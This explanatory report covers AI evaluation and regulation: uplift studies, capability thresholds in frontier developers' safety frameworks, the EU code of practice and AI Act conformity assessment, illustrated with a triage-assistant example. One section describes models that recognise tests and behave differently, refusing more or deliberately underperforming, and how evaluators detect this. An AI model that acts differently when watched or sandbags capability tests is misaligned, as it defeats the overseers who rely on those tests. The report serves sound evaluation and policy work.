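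A better rule is to decide beforehand how much uplift would be tolerable and require the upper end of the interval to be below it. The triage company treats its 90 per cent criterion in a similar way, but requires the lower end of the interval to be high enough. If the tolerable uplift were 15 points, the study of 80 people would fail, because its interval extends to 29 points. If the chatbot truly made no difference and a fifth of each group succeeded, a study with about 110 people in each group would have an 80 per cent chance of passing.

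*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects all statistical testing for uplift studies. It recommends describing how AI changes what people do, on the grounds that nobody currently uses these studies for a go/no-go decision. Description is useful because it can reveal what a success rate would not. For example, watching volunteers may show that the chatbot's advice is good but people recite it unconvincingly. But companies refer to uplift in their capability thresholds, and deciding whether a model has crossed one requires an estimate with a margin of error.

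### Guidance on uplift studies

NIST's draft on uplift, SP 2400-801, is still open for comment. Its recommendations may change, so evaluators who follow it should record which version they used.

*Principles and Guidelines* contains 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI, based on practice in medicine, psychology and other fields. They cover whether a study measures the right thing, whether AI caused the observed difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support it and whether others can check it.

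Contamination of the control group is a particular problem in AI trials because anyone can open a chatbot, whereas participants in a drug trial usually cannot get the experimental drug elsewhere. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported occasional use of AI tools, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risks, also warns that participants who know each other may share information. Both problems make the groups more alike and so tend to hide uplift.

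STREAM notes that incentives can greatly affect how well participants do. Volunteers with no reason to care about the task might give up where a determined person would continue. STREAM also provisionally recommends that reports state what a study does and doesn't have the power to show, especially when the sample is small.

Another difficulty is that models change during a study. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends fixing the version, because otherwise nobody knows which model produced the effect. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants new models as companies released them, including ChatGPT-5 in August 2025. Their approach is more realistic, since a malicious user would also switch to a better model, but a fixed version is more useful for deciding whether to release a particular model.

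### The unfinished NIST guideline on misuse

The United States once planned a broader guideline, NIST AI 800-1, for developers of foundation models that people could deliberately misuse to cause harm. The US AI Safety Institute published the first draft in July 2024 and the second in January 2025. The draft guideline treated measurement as one step in managing that risk, alongside anticipating misuse, protecting the model from theft and watching for misuse after release.

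The U.S. AI Safety Institute invited comments on the second draft of its *Guidelines* (2024) until 15 March 2025. It had not published a final version when it became CAISI that June, and the centre's later drafts have focused on measurement.

The centre's partnerships also produce tests. In October 2026 Scale published DualChem, a benchmark intended to help government agencies assess the risks of AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that DualChem was the first benchmark from Scale's partnership with the centre. The old draft of AI 800-1 is still worth reading for how such tests fit into managing misuse, but a company should not present it as a current NIST guideline.

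### Models that recognise a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reported that models had begun to distinguish tests from real use more often. Dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release.

Propensity tests are probably the most vulnerable to a model detecting that it is being tested, because they depend on the model behaving as it normally would. A model that detects a safeguard test might refuse more often than it does with real users, and one that detects a capability test might perform below its ability. Uplift studies are somewhat less vulnerable, since people work with the model for hours on a real task, but a model could still detect that many people were asking about the same unusual exercise.

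One way evaluators can respond is to make tests more realistic, for example by basing them on real conversations, with the users' permission, instead of tidy invented ones. This removes obvious clues that the conversation is a test, but evaluators can't be sure that none remain.

The supplier can also search the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test. Suppose the supplier runs 1,000 conversations, and in 200 of them the reasoning mentions a possible test. The model suggests exaggerating symptoms in none of those 200 and in 16 of the other 800. The overall rate is 1.6 per cent, but it rises to 2 per cent when the 200 are excluded. The supplier should report both figures. Even 2 per cent may be too low, since the model may not mention every suspicion. The two sets of conversations may also differ in other ways, for instance if the model was suspicious mainly of the strangest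 scenarios.

Researchers with access to a model's internal workings can look for patterns of activity that appear when the model recognises that it is being tested, weaken them and run the test again. If harmful behaviour becomes more frequent, the original result was probably too favourable. But weakening the patterns may also change other behaviour, and outside evaluators rarely have this access.

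The most direct check is to compare test results with behaviour in real use, where privacy rules allow it. If a supplier found harmful advice in 2 per cent of test conversations before release and then finds it in 6 per cent of similar conversations with the public, the supplier should stop relying on that test. The drawback is that some people will already have followed the advice.

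## Deciding on release with capability thresholds

The supplier of the triage company's language model wants to release a new version to the public. The supplier doesn't know what millions of people will do with the model and has no accident records for the worst things they might do, so a limit on serious harm per 100,000 arrivals, like the one for the triage assistant, would not help it decide. Developers of the most capable models therefore use capability thresholds, which are levels of measured or estimated capability at which the developer has to add stronger safeguards or stop.

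### From a test score to a duty

A developer begins with a threat scenario. Suppose it fears that someone with no training in hacking could use the model to shut down a hospital's computers, so that ambulances have to drive to the next town. To make that possible, the model would have to carry out the attack from the first break-in to the shutdown with little human help. The developer sets its threshold at that capability.

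The supplier tests for the capability with 100 tasks on simulated hospital networks, because it cannot attack a real hospital. It decides that a model that solves 50 per cent of the tasks has reached the threshold. (All the numbers about the supplier are invented.) A careful supplier also leaves a margin by acting at a lower score, such as 30 per cent, because a test can miss some of what a model can do.

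The supplier then chooses the safeguards required for a model that reaches the threshold. It might sell the model only to customers whose identity it has checked, block requests for help with hacking, and protect the model's files from theft. Finally, a named manager compares the score with the threshold, checks that the safeguards work, and decides whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

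A developer's duty to reduce risk can begin before release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with High capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches the higher Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan a release. This makes sense for a model that would be dangerous if a thief copied it or an employee misused it.

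### One model with two scores

The new model solves 38 of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 29 to 48 per cent, entirely below the threshold, so the supplier prepares to release the model.

Then an engineer notices that the model had no way to run the code it wrote. She gives it a tool for running code and more time for each task, uses a separate set of practice tasks to adjust the instructions, and repeats the test. The model now solves 56 tasks, with an interval from 46 to 65 per cent.

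The model is the same in both runs. The first confidence interval did not reflect the poor set-up because it accounts only for random variation in which tasks were chosen. The release decision also depends on the rule for interpreting the score.

| The supplier restricts the model if | First run, 38% | Second run, 56% |
|---|---|---|
| The score is at least 50% | Release | Restrict |
| The upper end of the interval is at least 50% | Release | Restrict |
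| The lower end of the interval is at least 50% | Release | Release |
| The score is at least 30%, which leaves a margin of 20 points | Restrict | Restrict |

A supplier that compares the lower end of the interval with the threshold needs strong evidence of danger before it withholds a model, and would release one that is probably over the threshold. Using the upper end is more cautious, but only the margin would have stopped the release after the first run.

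The more relevant score depends on the threat scenario. If anyone can download a similar tool for free, an untrained attacker will have it, and the supplier should use 56 per cent. If the improvements took a team of specialists six months, 38 per cent might be the better estimate for that attacker, at least until someone publishes the improvements. The supplier should decide this before testing, because a company whose model has just scored 38 per cent has little reason to look for ways to raise the score.

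### Whether the argument for thresholds holds

The argument for thresholds has four premises: the harm a model could do rises with its capability, the test tracks that capability, the company sets the threshold before it sees the result, and the safeguards are ready when the model reaches the threshold. If all four hold, the safeguards will be in place before the model becomes dangerous.

More capable models can generally do more harm, but the harm does not rise in proportion to capability. For example, a weapon might require good planning and then difficult laboratory work. If a group has a 50 per cent chance of planning well and a 1 per cent chance of then succeeding in the laboratory, its overall chance is 0.5 per cent. A model that made the planning perfect would raise the overall chance only to 1 per cent, while one that raised the chance of laboratory success to 10 per cent would raise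 it to 5 per cent. Harm also depends on who can use the model and how well the targets defend themselves, perhaps with the same model.

Real developers have also had trouble tracking capability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its safety policy's change log that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, though it thought a large underestimate of capability was unlikely (Anthropic, 2026). In one domain, it had also not designed its tests to establish the safety buffer in its policy, because its methods could not predict one with confidence. In February 2026, it reported that confidently ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was becoming harder and required more subjective judgements than it would like.

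Companies do revise the wording of their thresholds, although setting a threshold in advance should stop a company from moving it when a model comes close. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons used to apply to models that could "significantly help" certain groups. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball et al., 2026) reports that in April 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that many models already met a literal reading of this threshold, which it thought did not match the risk. Anthropic rewrote the threshold in May, and under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) a model must now be able to replace scarce, world-leading specialists to meet it.

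The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, also lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. The new wordings may describe the dangers better, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether a change corrects a threshold or conveniently weakens it. Anthropic does publish copies with the changes marked for its updates since April 2026. Although it has written the thresholds in advance, it states that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed one.

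Safeguards are not always ready either. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an upcoming model, Astra. It tightened its security controls and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet them. The threshold clearly led the company to act quickly, but some of the necessary controls were evidently missing when the result came in.

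A company without adequate safeguards can still choose to pause. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that unconditional commitment in February 2026, arguing that if only careful companies stop, the least careful ones will set the pace. It now promises to delay a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it remains free to pause at other times. On 30 November 2026 it announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). A voluntary pause can protect people as well as a compulsory one, but outsiders cannot rely on a company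 to make one.

### Three companies' thresholds for cyber attacks

The table compares how three leading developers' frameworks deal with cyber attacks. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker does not yet know about.

| Company and level | What the model has to be able to do | What the company then does |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold for cyber attacks | No specific duty |
| OpenAI, High | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice | Adds safeguards before release |
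| OpenAI, Critical | Find and exploit zero-day flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Adds safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind | Help with high-impact attacks enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | Chooses from a list of possible measures |

According to Anthropic (2026), its current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still in force on 2 December. It has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, for automated research, and for AI systems that could sabotage important work. An earlier version mentioned cyber attacks but left the threshold and the safeguards undecided, and Anthropic dropped the category in February. The Google DeepMind wording is from September 2025, when Google DeepMind (2025) announced sharper definitions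 of its most critical threats. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in certain domains.

OpenAI's thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google DeepMind's threshold describes the harm that would follow. A model could therefore reach OpenAI's High level but not Google DeepMind's, for example if the likely targets had good defences.

Anterola and colleagues compare two models from April 2026 on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI classified its model as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview did better but triggered no threshold, because Anthropic had none. Anthropic still limited the model to selected organisations, but outsiders had no rule against which to check that decision.

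### How SaferAI scored the companies' frameworks

Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a summit in Seoul in 2024. Stelling, Murray and colleagues assessed all twelve for the research organisation SaferAI in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). They took 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent (no mention) to 100 per cent (exemplary). Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider".

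| Dimension | Median | Highest score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | Anthropic, 34% | 54% |

The peer ceiling is the score a hypothetical framework would get if it copied the best provision any company has on each criterion. The overall peer ceiling is three times the median score, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying provisions that others already have. Cohere had the lowest overall score, at 8 per cent.

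The ceiling is lowest for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes thresholds. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less for numerical capability thresholds. None scored more than 10 per cent for a measurable standard that its safeguards against misuse must meet, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get round them. Companies that define severe harm do so on very different scales. xAI refers to more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage, and OpenAI to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. No company states how probable such harm may be before the risk becomes unacceptable, although probability is one of the two parts of the European risk management draft's definition of risk.

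Commitments to stop are also weak. The four highest-scoring companies got 50 per cent on that criterion, and most of the rest got 25 per cent or less.

These scores apply to documents, so a company could score well by making detailed promises and then ignoring them. The researchers also scored only the presence of a commitment, not its quality, so a company could do well with a clear threshold set far too high.

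The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third with 24 per cent. AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Meta 5 per cent, while SaferAI gave it 21. Both gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent. SaferAI's ranking is therefore less useful than its list of missing elements. Anthropic's score also applies to version 2.2 of its policy, which it has since rewritten.

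### The EU's code of practice

The AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. These providers have no harmonised standards to follow because the Commission's request for standards did not cover their models. The Act lets them rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard is published. Independent experts drafted the code in less than a year, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

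Companies that sign the code's Safety and Security chapter agree to:

- write a safety framework and keep it up to date
- assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over AI
- define measurable levels for each of these risks in terms of capability, including at least one level that the model has not reached
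- include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and not go ahead if it is unacceptable
- bring in outside evaluators, with some exceptions
- send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before release, and report serious incidents afterwards

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets requirements for the tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations have to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result has internal validity if it is correct for the test conditions and does not come from a mistake, such as a leftover solution file. It has external validity if it holds in real use, and it is reproducible if another team gets the same result with the same materials.

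The supplier's score of 38 per cent could be reproducible and free of mistakes but would lack external validity if real attackers can run their programs. The appendix also requires elicitation that matches what realistic attackers could do, so a supplier that had signed the code should use the score of 56 per cent if those attackers would have the tool.

The requirement for measurable levels goes further than Anthropic's policy, which leaves the choice of tests open. Some companies write separate documents to address legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices align with the code and with Californian law, but it still bases its decisions on its Preparedness Framework.

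### Training compute as a stand-in for capability

To identify models with systemic risk, EU law uses a figure that requires no capability test. Under Article 51 of the AI Act, authorities presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers often estimate the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

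6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴

This model falls just below the threshold, but with 17 trillion tokens it would be just above.

A company can work out this figure before training ends, and poor elicitation cannot lower it. But it measures the computation used to train a model, not what the model can do. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year, a rate Anthropic uses in an illustration. If a model took 10²⁵ operations to train, one with the same capabilities would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, far below the threshold.

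Training compute also leaves out the computing a model does when people use it. On the simulated company network, performance improved by up to 59 per cent when models could use 100 million tokens instead of 10 million.

The Act addresses some of these problems. A provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the compute threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold. Compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor way to decide which safeguards they need.

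### A proposal for common thresholds

Anterola and colleagues propose minimum thresholds for all companies, with a shared way to measure them. Any company could still set stricter ones. For cyber attacks and biological weapons, they start from expected harm:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They compare this figure with and without AI for each type of attack. For example, they assume 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. A model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 10 per cent more attempts, of which 60 per cent succeed and cost $4 million each:

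5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across ten types of attack, the extra harm depends heavily on who can use the model.

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | $135.8 billion |
| The public, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| The public, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.32 billion |
| The company's own staff | Less than $0.01 billion |

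The researchers use $1 billion as a reference point. A Californian law counts that much damage as catastrophic, though it applies the figure to a single incident, not a yearly total. To get below $1 billion, the company would have to cut harmful access to about 1.5 per cent of its level under public release.

The proposed cyber threshold uses a token budget instead of these dollar amounts. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its model sometimes completes the whole 32-step attack with 100 million tokens. To avoid reacting to a single lucky success, the researchers require the lower end of an exact confidence interval to be above zero, but one success always meets that requirement. The chance of reaching the threshold therefore depends heavily on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a 40 per cent chance of at least one success in 10 attempts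 and a 92 per cent chance in 50. The researchers call for fixing the number of attempts in advance but do not give one.

The harm estimates also fit the threshold badly. By the same calculation, a model that never completes the attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm, 50 times the reference point, mainly through phishing and other simple crimes.

The researchers admit several limitations. Most of the inputs are their own assumptions, including how well vetting keeps out criminals. The calculation uses an estimate of $500 billion a year for worldwide cybercrime damage, but the figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out the help that AI gives to defenders. Their two estimates of how often a model would complete an attack on a company network are 60 per cent and 8.4 per cent, and they cannot explain the difference.

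For biological weapons, they propose no threshold value because there have been almost no sophisticated attacks to learn from. They also found no test that is hard enough for current models, accepted across companies, and covers every step from planning an attack to releasing the weapon. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest. The trials measured an uplift of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just below the company's threshold of 2, but they were small and Anthropic reported no margin of error.

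The proposal describes what a future biological threshold should look like. Experts would estimate how much AI helps at each stage, and a simulation would combine their estimates. A model would reach the threshold if at least one run in ten showed uplift above a set level, such as double, and the gains came from the physical and laboratory stages.

Automated AI research could lead to harm in more than one way, so the researchers base its threshold on the speed of AI progress. A model would reach the threshold if its company's progress were at least five times its earlier rate for at least three months. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is about 2.7 times the earlier rate of 16.4 points a year, well below the threshold.

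The figure of five comes from OpenAI's threshold, while Anthropic's requires only a doubling. The researchers treat the two as equivalent because twice the speed for a year and five times the speed for three months both produce one extra year of progress. But a company that worked at twice the speed for ten years would gain ten extra years of progress without reaching the common threshold. The proposal is therefore much laxer than Anthropic's policy for a steady acceleration.

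The proposed threshold is also based only on existing models. According to Zinner (2026) in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress, it had met its own threshold for automated AI research. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest model did not meet that threshold. The proposal cannot account for such a forecast. The researchers acknowledge that a company could also stay below their proposed threshold by delaying a release.

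### Whether to fix common thresholds now

Common thresholds would make it harder for companies to gain an advantage by being lax. A company that restricts its model can lose customers to a rival that has an equally capable model and no threshold. California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework but not for having a weak one, which gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague. Anthropic recommends that third parties judge developers' safety arguments and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence. In April, a common threshold would have required stronger safeguards for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview.

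The argument against fixing thresholds now is that the measurements are immature. Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, no longer separates the leading models, because they solve about 93 per cent of it. Two models had crossed the lowest cyber threshold three months before the proposal came out, so a law based on the proposal would have been late. A regulator that accepted the supplier's figure of 38 per cent would have officially approved a dangerous model. For biological weapons, any number chosen today would be a guess, and the slow pace of European standards suggests that a bad number could stay in force for years.

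These problems are a reason to be careful with fixed scores, but regulators could already require every company to follow the same testing procedure. Each company would test for the same threat scenarios, give the model the tools and budget of a realistic attacker, let an outside team try to raise the score, and publish the result with its margin of error.

A common minimum threshold for cyber attacks, where the evidence is best, seems worth setting now, with an expiry date to force a review. A common numerical threshold for biological weapons should wait for better tests. Until then, companies can still act on suspicion, as OpenAI did when it treated GPT-5 as High capability in biology without definitive evidence.

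Such a procedure would have required the supplier to let its model run code from the start. The first score would then have been about 56 per cent, and the supplier would have released the model only to vetted customers.

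## Showing conformity and keeping it up to date

Suppose the triage company's finished assistant has passed the test on 400 urgent patients. The company still has to convince people who did not see the test, such as a hospital's buyer or a government inspector. Conformity assessment is the procedure for doing that. In the EU, it is easier for a company that can cite a harmonised standard. AI has had one such standard, EN 18286 on quality management, since October 2026.

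### From a request to the Official Journal

The table follows EN 18286 through each step. The dates come from European Parliament Research, Digital Policy Alert and a catalogue entry for CEN's *EN 18286* (2026).

| Step | What happens | EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for a standard | May 2023, revised June 2025 |
| Drafting | Experts in JTC 21 write the text | Draft dated October 2025 |
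| Enquiry | National standards bodies and the public comment | From late 2025 |
| Formal vote | National standards bodies accept or reject the text | Closed 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard and then publish it | 12 July 2026 |
| Citation | The Commission checks the text and cites it in the Official Journal | 14 October 2026 |

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft could skip the vote after a positive enquiry. JTC 21 would then start preparing the next version immediately after publication and deal with the enquiry comments there. EN 18286 apparently had its vote anyway. Skipping the vote could save months on the later standards, but companies might build their procedures on a text that the committee already knows it has to correct.

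European Commission officials follow the drafting but do not write or vote. The Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that seven officials were registered as observers in JTC 21. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how the standards fitted together.

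For the final check, the Commission uses a list of criteria agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and its tests should be reproducible. Its requirements should concern the product, not the company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits that last criterion badly, since its October 2025 draft has one clause on competence and another on resources. This is hard to avoid, because the standard supports Article 17 of the AI Act, which regulates how a provider runs its organisation.

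The European Parliament or a member state can still object after the citation. The Commission then decides whether to keep the citation, restrict it or withdraw it.

### What the citation covers

Sources give different dates for EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC announced its publication on 30 July, the catalogue gives 4 August, and European Parliament Research gives October. The date with legal effect is 14 October, when Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 appeared in the Official Journal.

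The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the cited standard, or the cited part of it, covers. Annex ZA of the standard matches its clauses to articles of the AI Act. The Commission can restrict a citation, so the triage company should read both the citation decision and the annex before it tells a customer what complying with the standard shows.

EN 18286 does not create a presumption that the assistant is accurate. Article 15 of the Act covers accuracy and robustness, Article 9 covers risk management and Article 10 covers data quality. Separate standards for these articles are still in development.

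Even for Article 17, the presumption of conformity is slightly unclear. The European Commission's revised request for standards describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but an amendment to the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), refers to a presumption for the part of the Act that includes Article 17. The Commission evidently thinks a quality management standard can give the presumption, since it assessed ISO/IEC 42001 for that purpose. An inspector would probably agree, but only a court could settle the question.

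The same amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The triage assistant probably belongs to both groups, so the company should plan for the earlier date.

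A product already on the market when the rules start to apply gets a grace period. If the company lawfully sells one copy before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model of the assistant under the old rules until it significantly changes the design. Products intended for public authorities, presumably including an assistant built for public hospitals, have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The grace period spares companies from reassessing products that have worked well for years, but it also rewards a company that rushes out a first copy in November 2027.

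### EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001

A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on AI management systems, may still need another standard. Both cover policies, responsibilities, records and improvement, but the Commission found basic differences in what "risk" means and in what the management system is for.

ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 has the narrower aim of ensuring quality, which it treats as meeting every requirement that the AI Act places on providers. An organisation could conform to ISO/IEC 42001 without selling any AI product, for example if it only uses other companies' software.

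| | EN 18286 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Meet the AI Act's requirements for providers | Manage an organisation's AI responsibly and in line with its objectives |
| Main risks | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | Effects of uncertainty on the organisation's objectives, with a separate assessment of effects on people |
| Typical question from an auditor | How do you know that this product met the law on the day you sold it? | How did you choose your AI risks and controls, and do the controls work? |
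| Records an auditor would read | Compliance strategy, test plans and results, changes to the product, incident reports | AI policy, risk assessment, impact assessments, list of chosen controls with reasons |
| Presumption of conformity | Yes, for what the citation covers | No |

An auditor using EN 18286 would ask the triage company for its contract with the language model's supplier, because the draft has a clause on the supply chain. Other clauses cover verification and validation, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. An annex describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system might affect, which here could mean patients who don't speak the local language well.

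An auditor working from ISO/IEC 42001 would start with the organisation. The standard has an annex of controls, and the company has to explain which ones it uses and why it leaves out the others. For example, a company that buys its model might exclude the controls on training data, and an auditor could accept that.

The company can reuse most of its paperwork. The draft of EN 18286 includes tables that map it to ISO/IEC 42001 and to ISO 9001, the general quality standard. It also lets a medical device maker add the new requirements to the quality system it already runs under ISO 13485, instead of buying a second one.

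### A valid certificate and a failed test

Certificates for management systems usually last three years, with a shorter audit each year. Suppose an auditor visits the triage company in January. The company has a written test procedure and has followed it, and the records of the 400-patient test are complete. The auditor issues a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. (The dates and numbers in this example are invented.)

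In March the supplier replaces the language model with a new version. The company tests the assistant on 400 fresh notes about urgent patients, and it misses 48 of them. Its sensitivity is 88 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 84 to 91 per cent. It fails the criterion, because the lower end has to be at least 90 per cent. If the true rate is 88 per cent and the nurses still notice nine in ten mistakes, the expected harm is:

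10,000 × 0.12 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 12 cases per 100,000 arrivals

This is above the company's limit of 10, but the certificate is still valid. If the company keeps the old version in use, records the failure and asks the supplier for a correction, its management system has worked well, and the failed test is evidence of that. If the sales director releases the new version anyway, the company has broken its own procedure, but the auditor may not find out until the following January, by which time the assistant could have sorted tens of thousands of patients.

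EN 18286 would make the second case a clearer violation because it ties quality to the law's requirements, but the audit would not happen any sooner. The model could also get worse without anyone at the company knowing, for example if the supplier updated it without notice and nobody reran the test.

A hospital that sees a certificate should also ask for the latest test report, the version of the model the report applies to, and the version now running. If the two versions differ, the report is out of date.

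### Who checks the checkers

A company can assess its own conformity, or an outside body can assess it. Outside bodies need to show that they are competent, usually through accreditation. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, examines them against a standard written for their kind of work.

| Who does the checking | Standard for the checker | What the triage company gets |
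|---|---|---|
| The company itself | None | Its own declaration, which it has to back up with documents |
| Certifier of management systems | ISO/IEC 17021-1, with ISO/IEC 42006 for AI | A certificate that its procedures meet ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Certifier of products | ISO/IEC 17065 | A certificate that the assistant meets stated requirements |
| Test laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | A test report with a result and, where it matters, its uncertainty |

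ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets out what auditors of AI management systems must know and how certifiers should plan their audits. It makes the certificate more trustworthy as evidence about procedures, but auditors who follow it do not measure sensitivity.

The laboratory's report is the closest match to the 90 per cent criterion. Accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 covers only listed methods, so a laboratory accredited to test software for security flaws cannot claim accreditation for a triage test. It would need a validated method, suitable patient notes and doctors to label them. A certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 could then use the laboratory's result to decide whether the product meets the requirements. Together, these steps could answer the hospital's question properly, but they depend on a written requirement for triage software, which at present is the company's own 90 per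 cent criterion.

EU law determines how much of this is compulsory. If the assistant is a medical device, the company follows the assessment procedure for medical devices, even though the AI Act also lists triage as a high-risk use. Software that informs treatment decisions must usually be assessed by a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a member state. To check the AI Act requirements, the notified body can examine the test data and run further tests if the company's own don't satisfy it. It could therefore catch the failure that a management audit misses.

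If the assistant were not a medical device, the company would assess its own conformity. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems can currently require assessment by a notified body. Self-assessment is a light check for a product that decides how long a person with chest pain waits, so whether the assistant is classified as a medical device matters for patients.

There may not be enough qualified assessors. The European Parliament and Council introduced codes that show what each notified body is competent to assess. The triage company would need a body with both the medical device code and the code for generative AI systems, which covers products built on general-purpose models. Bodies that already assess medical devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the AI Act.

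### A trial of self-certification

*Self-certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes how researchers carried out such an assessment themselves on a system that recognises emotions in photographs of faces. No harmonised standards were available, so they used an assessment catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, and focused on two of the catalogue's six dimensions, reliability and fairness.

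The first version had weaknesses, including poor representation of some demographic groups in its data. The researchers used the catalogue to improve the system, and the second version was more accurate and met the criteria they had examined. They found the catalogue useful during development because it led to improvements and produced documentation, but they concluded that it could not replace harmonised standards as proof of legal compliance.

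The result is encouraging about catalogues but provides less evidence about self-certification. The same team built the system, chose the dimensions and judged the result, so the study could not show whether a company with a product to sell would be equally strict. The study also covered only one system.

The choice of system also raises a legal difficulty, because emotion recognition is one of the biometric uses in the AI Act. A provider may assess such a system itself only if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's own specifications. Until these exist for the relevant requirements, a notified body must assess the system, however good the provider's catalogue is.

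### An independent clearinghouse

A seller that pays for its own assessment can choose the assessor, and an assessor that fails too many customers may lose business. One proposed remedy is an independent clearinghouse, to which companies would send their systems and fees. It would pick a qualified evaluator, supply hidden test items and publish the result in a standard form. The triage company could not shop around for an easy test, and a hospital could compare its result with a competitor's.

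The clearinghouse could also reuse expensive materials. If doctors label 4,000 patient notes to find 400 urgent ones, ten companies could share the cost, which would benefit smaller companies most.

One objection to a central body is that its mistakes would affect every product it tests. If its triage notes all came from city hospitals, the test would be unsuitable for rural hospitals, which would have no other results to consult. Companies may also refuse to hand over trade secrets, and the law may prevent hospitals from sharing patient data. A body that depends on fees could come to favour its largest customers, while one that depends on a government could become a political target.

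If the clearinghouse publishes a good result and patients then come to harm, the company will blame the clearinghouse. The law would have to leave responsibility with the company.

These objections are good reasons to start small, with one field and at least two evaluators who use separate data. Triage would be a reasonable first field because several companies could sell similar products and the outcome is fairly easy to define. The clearinghouse should publish results and leave the hospital or regulator to set the acceptable limit.

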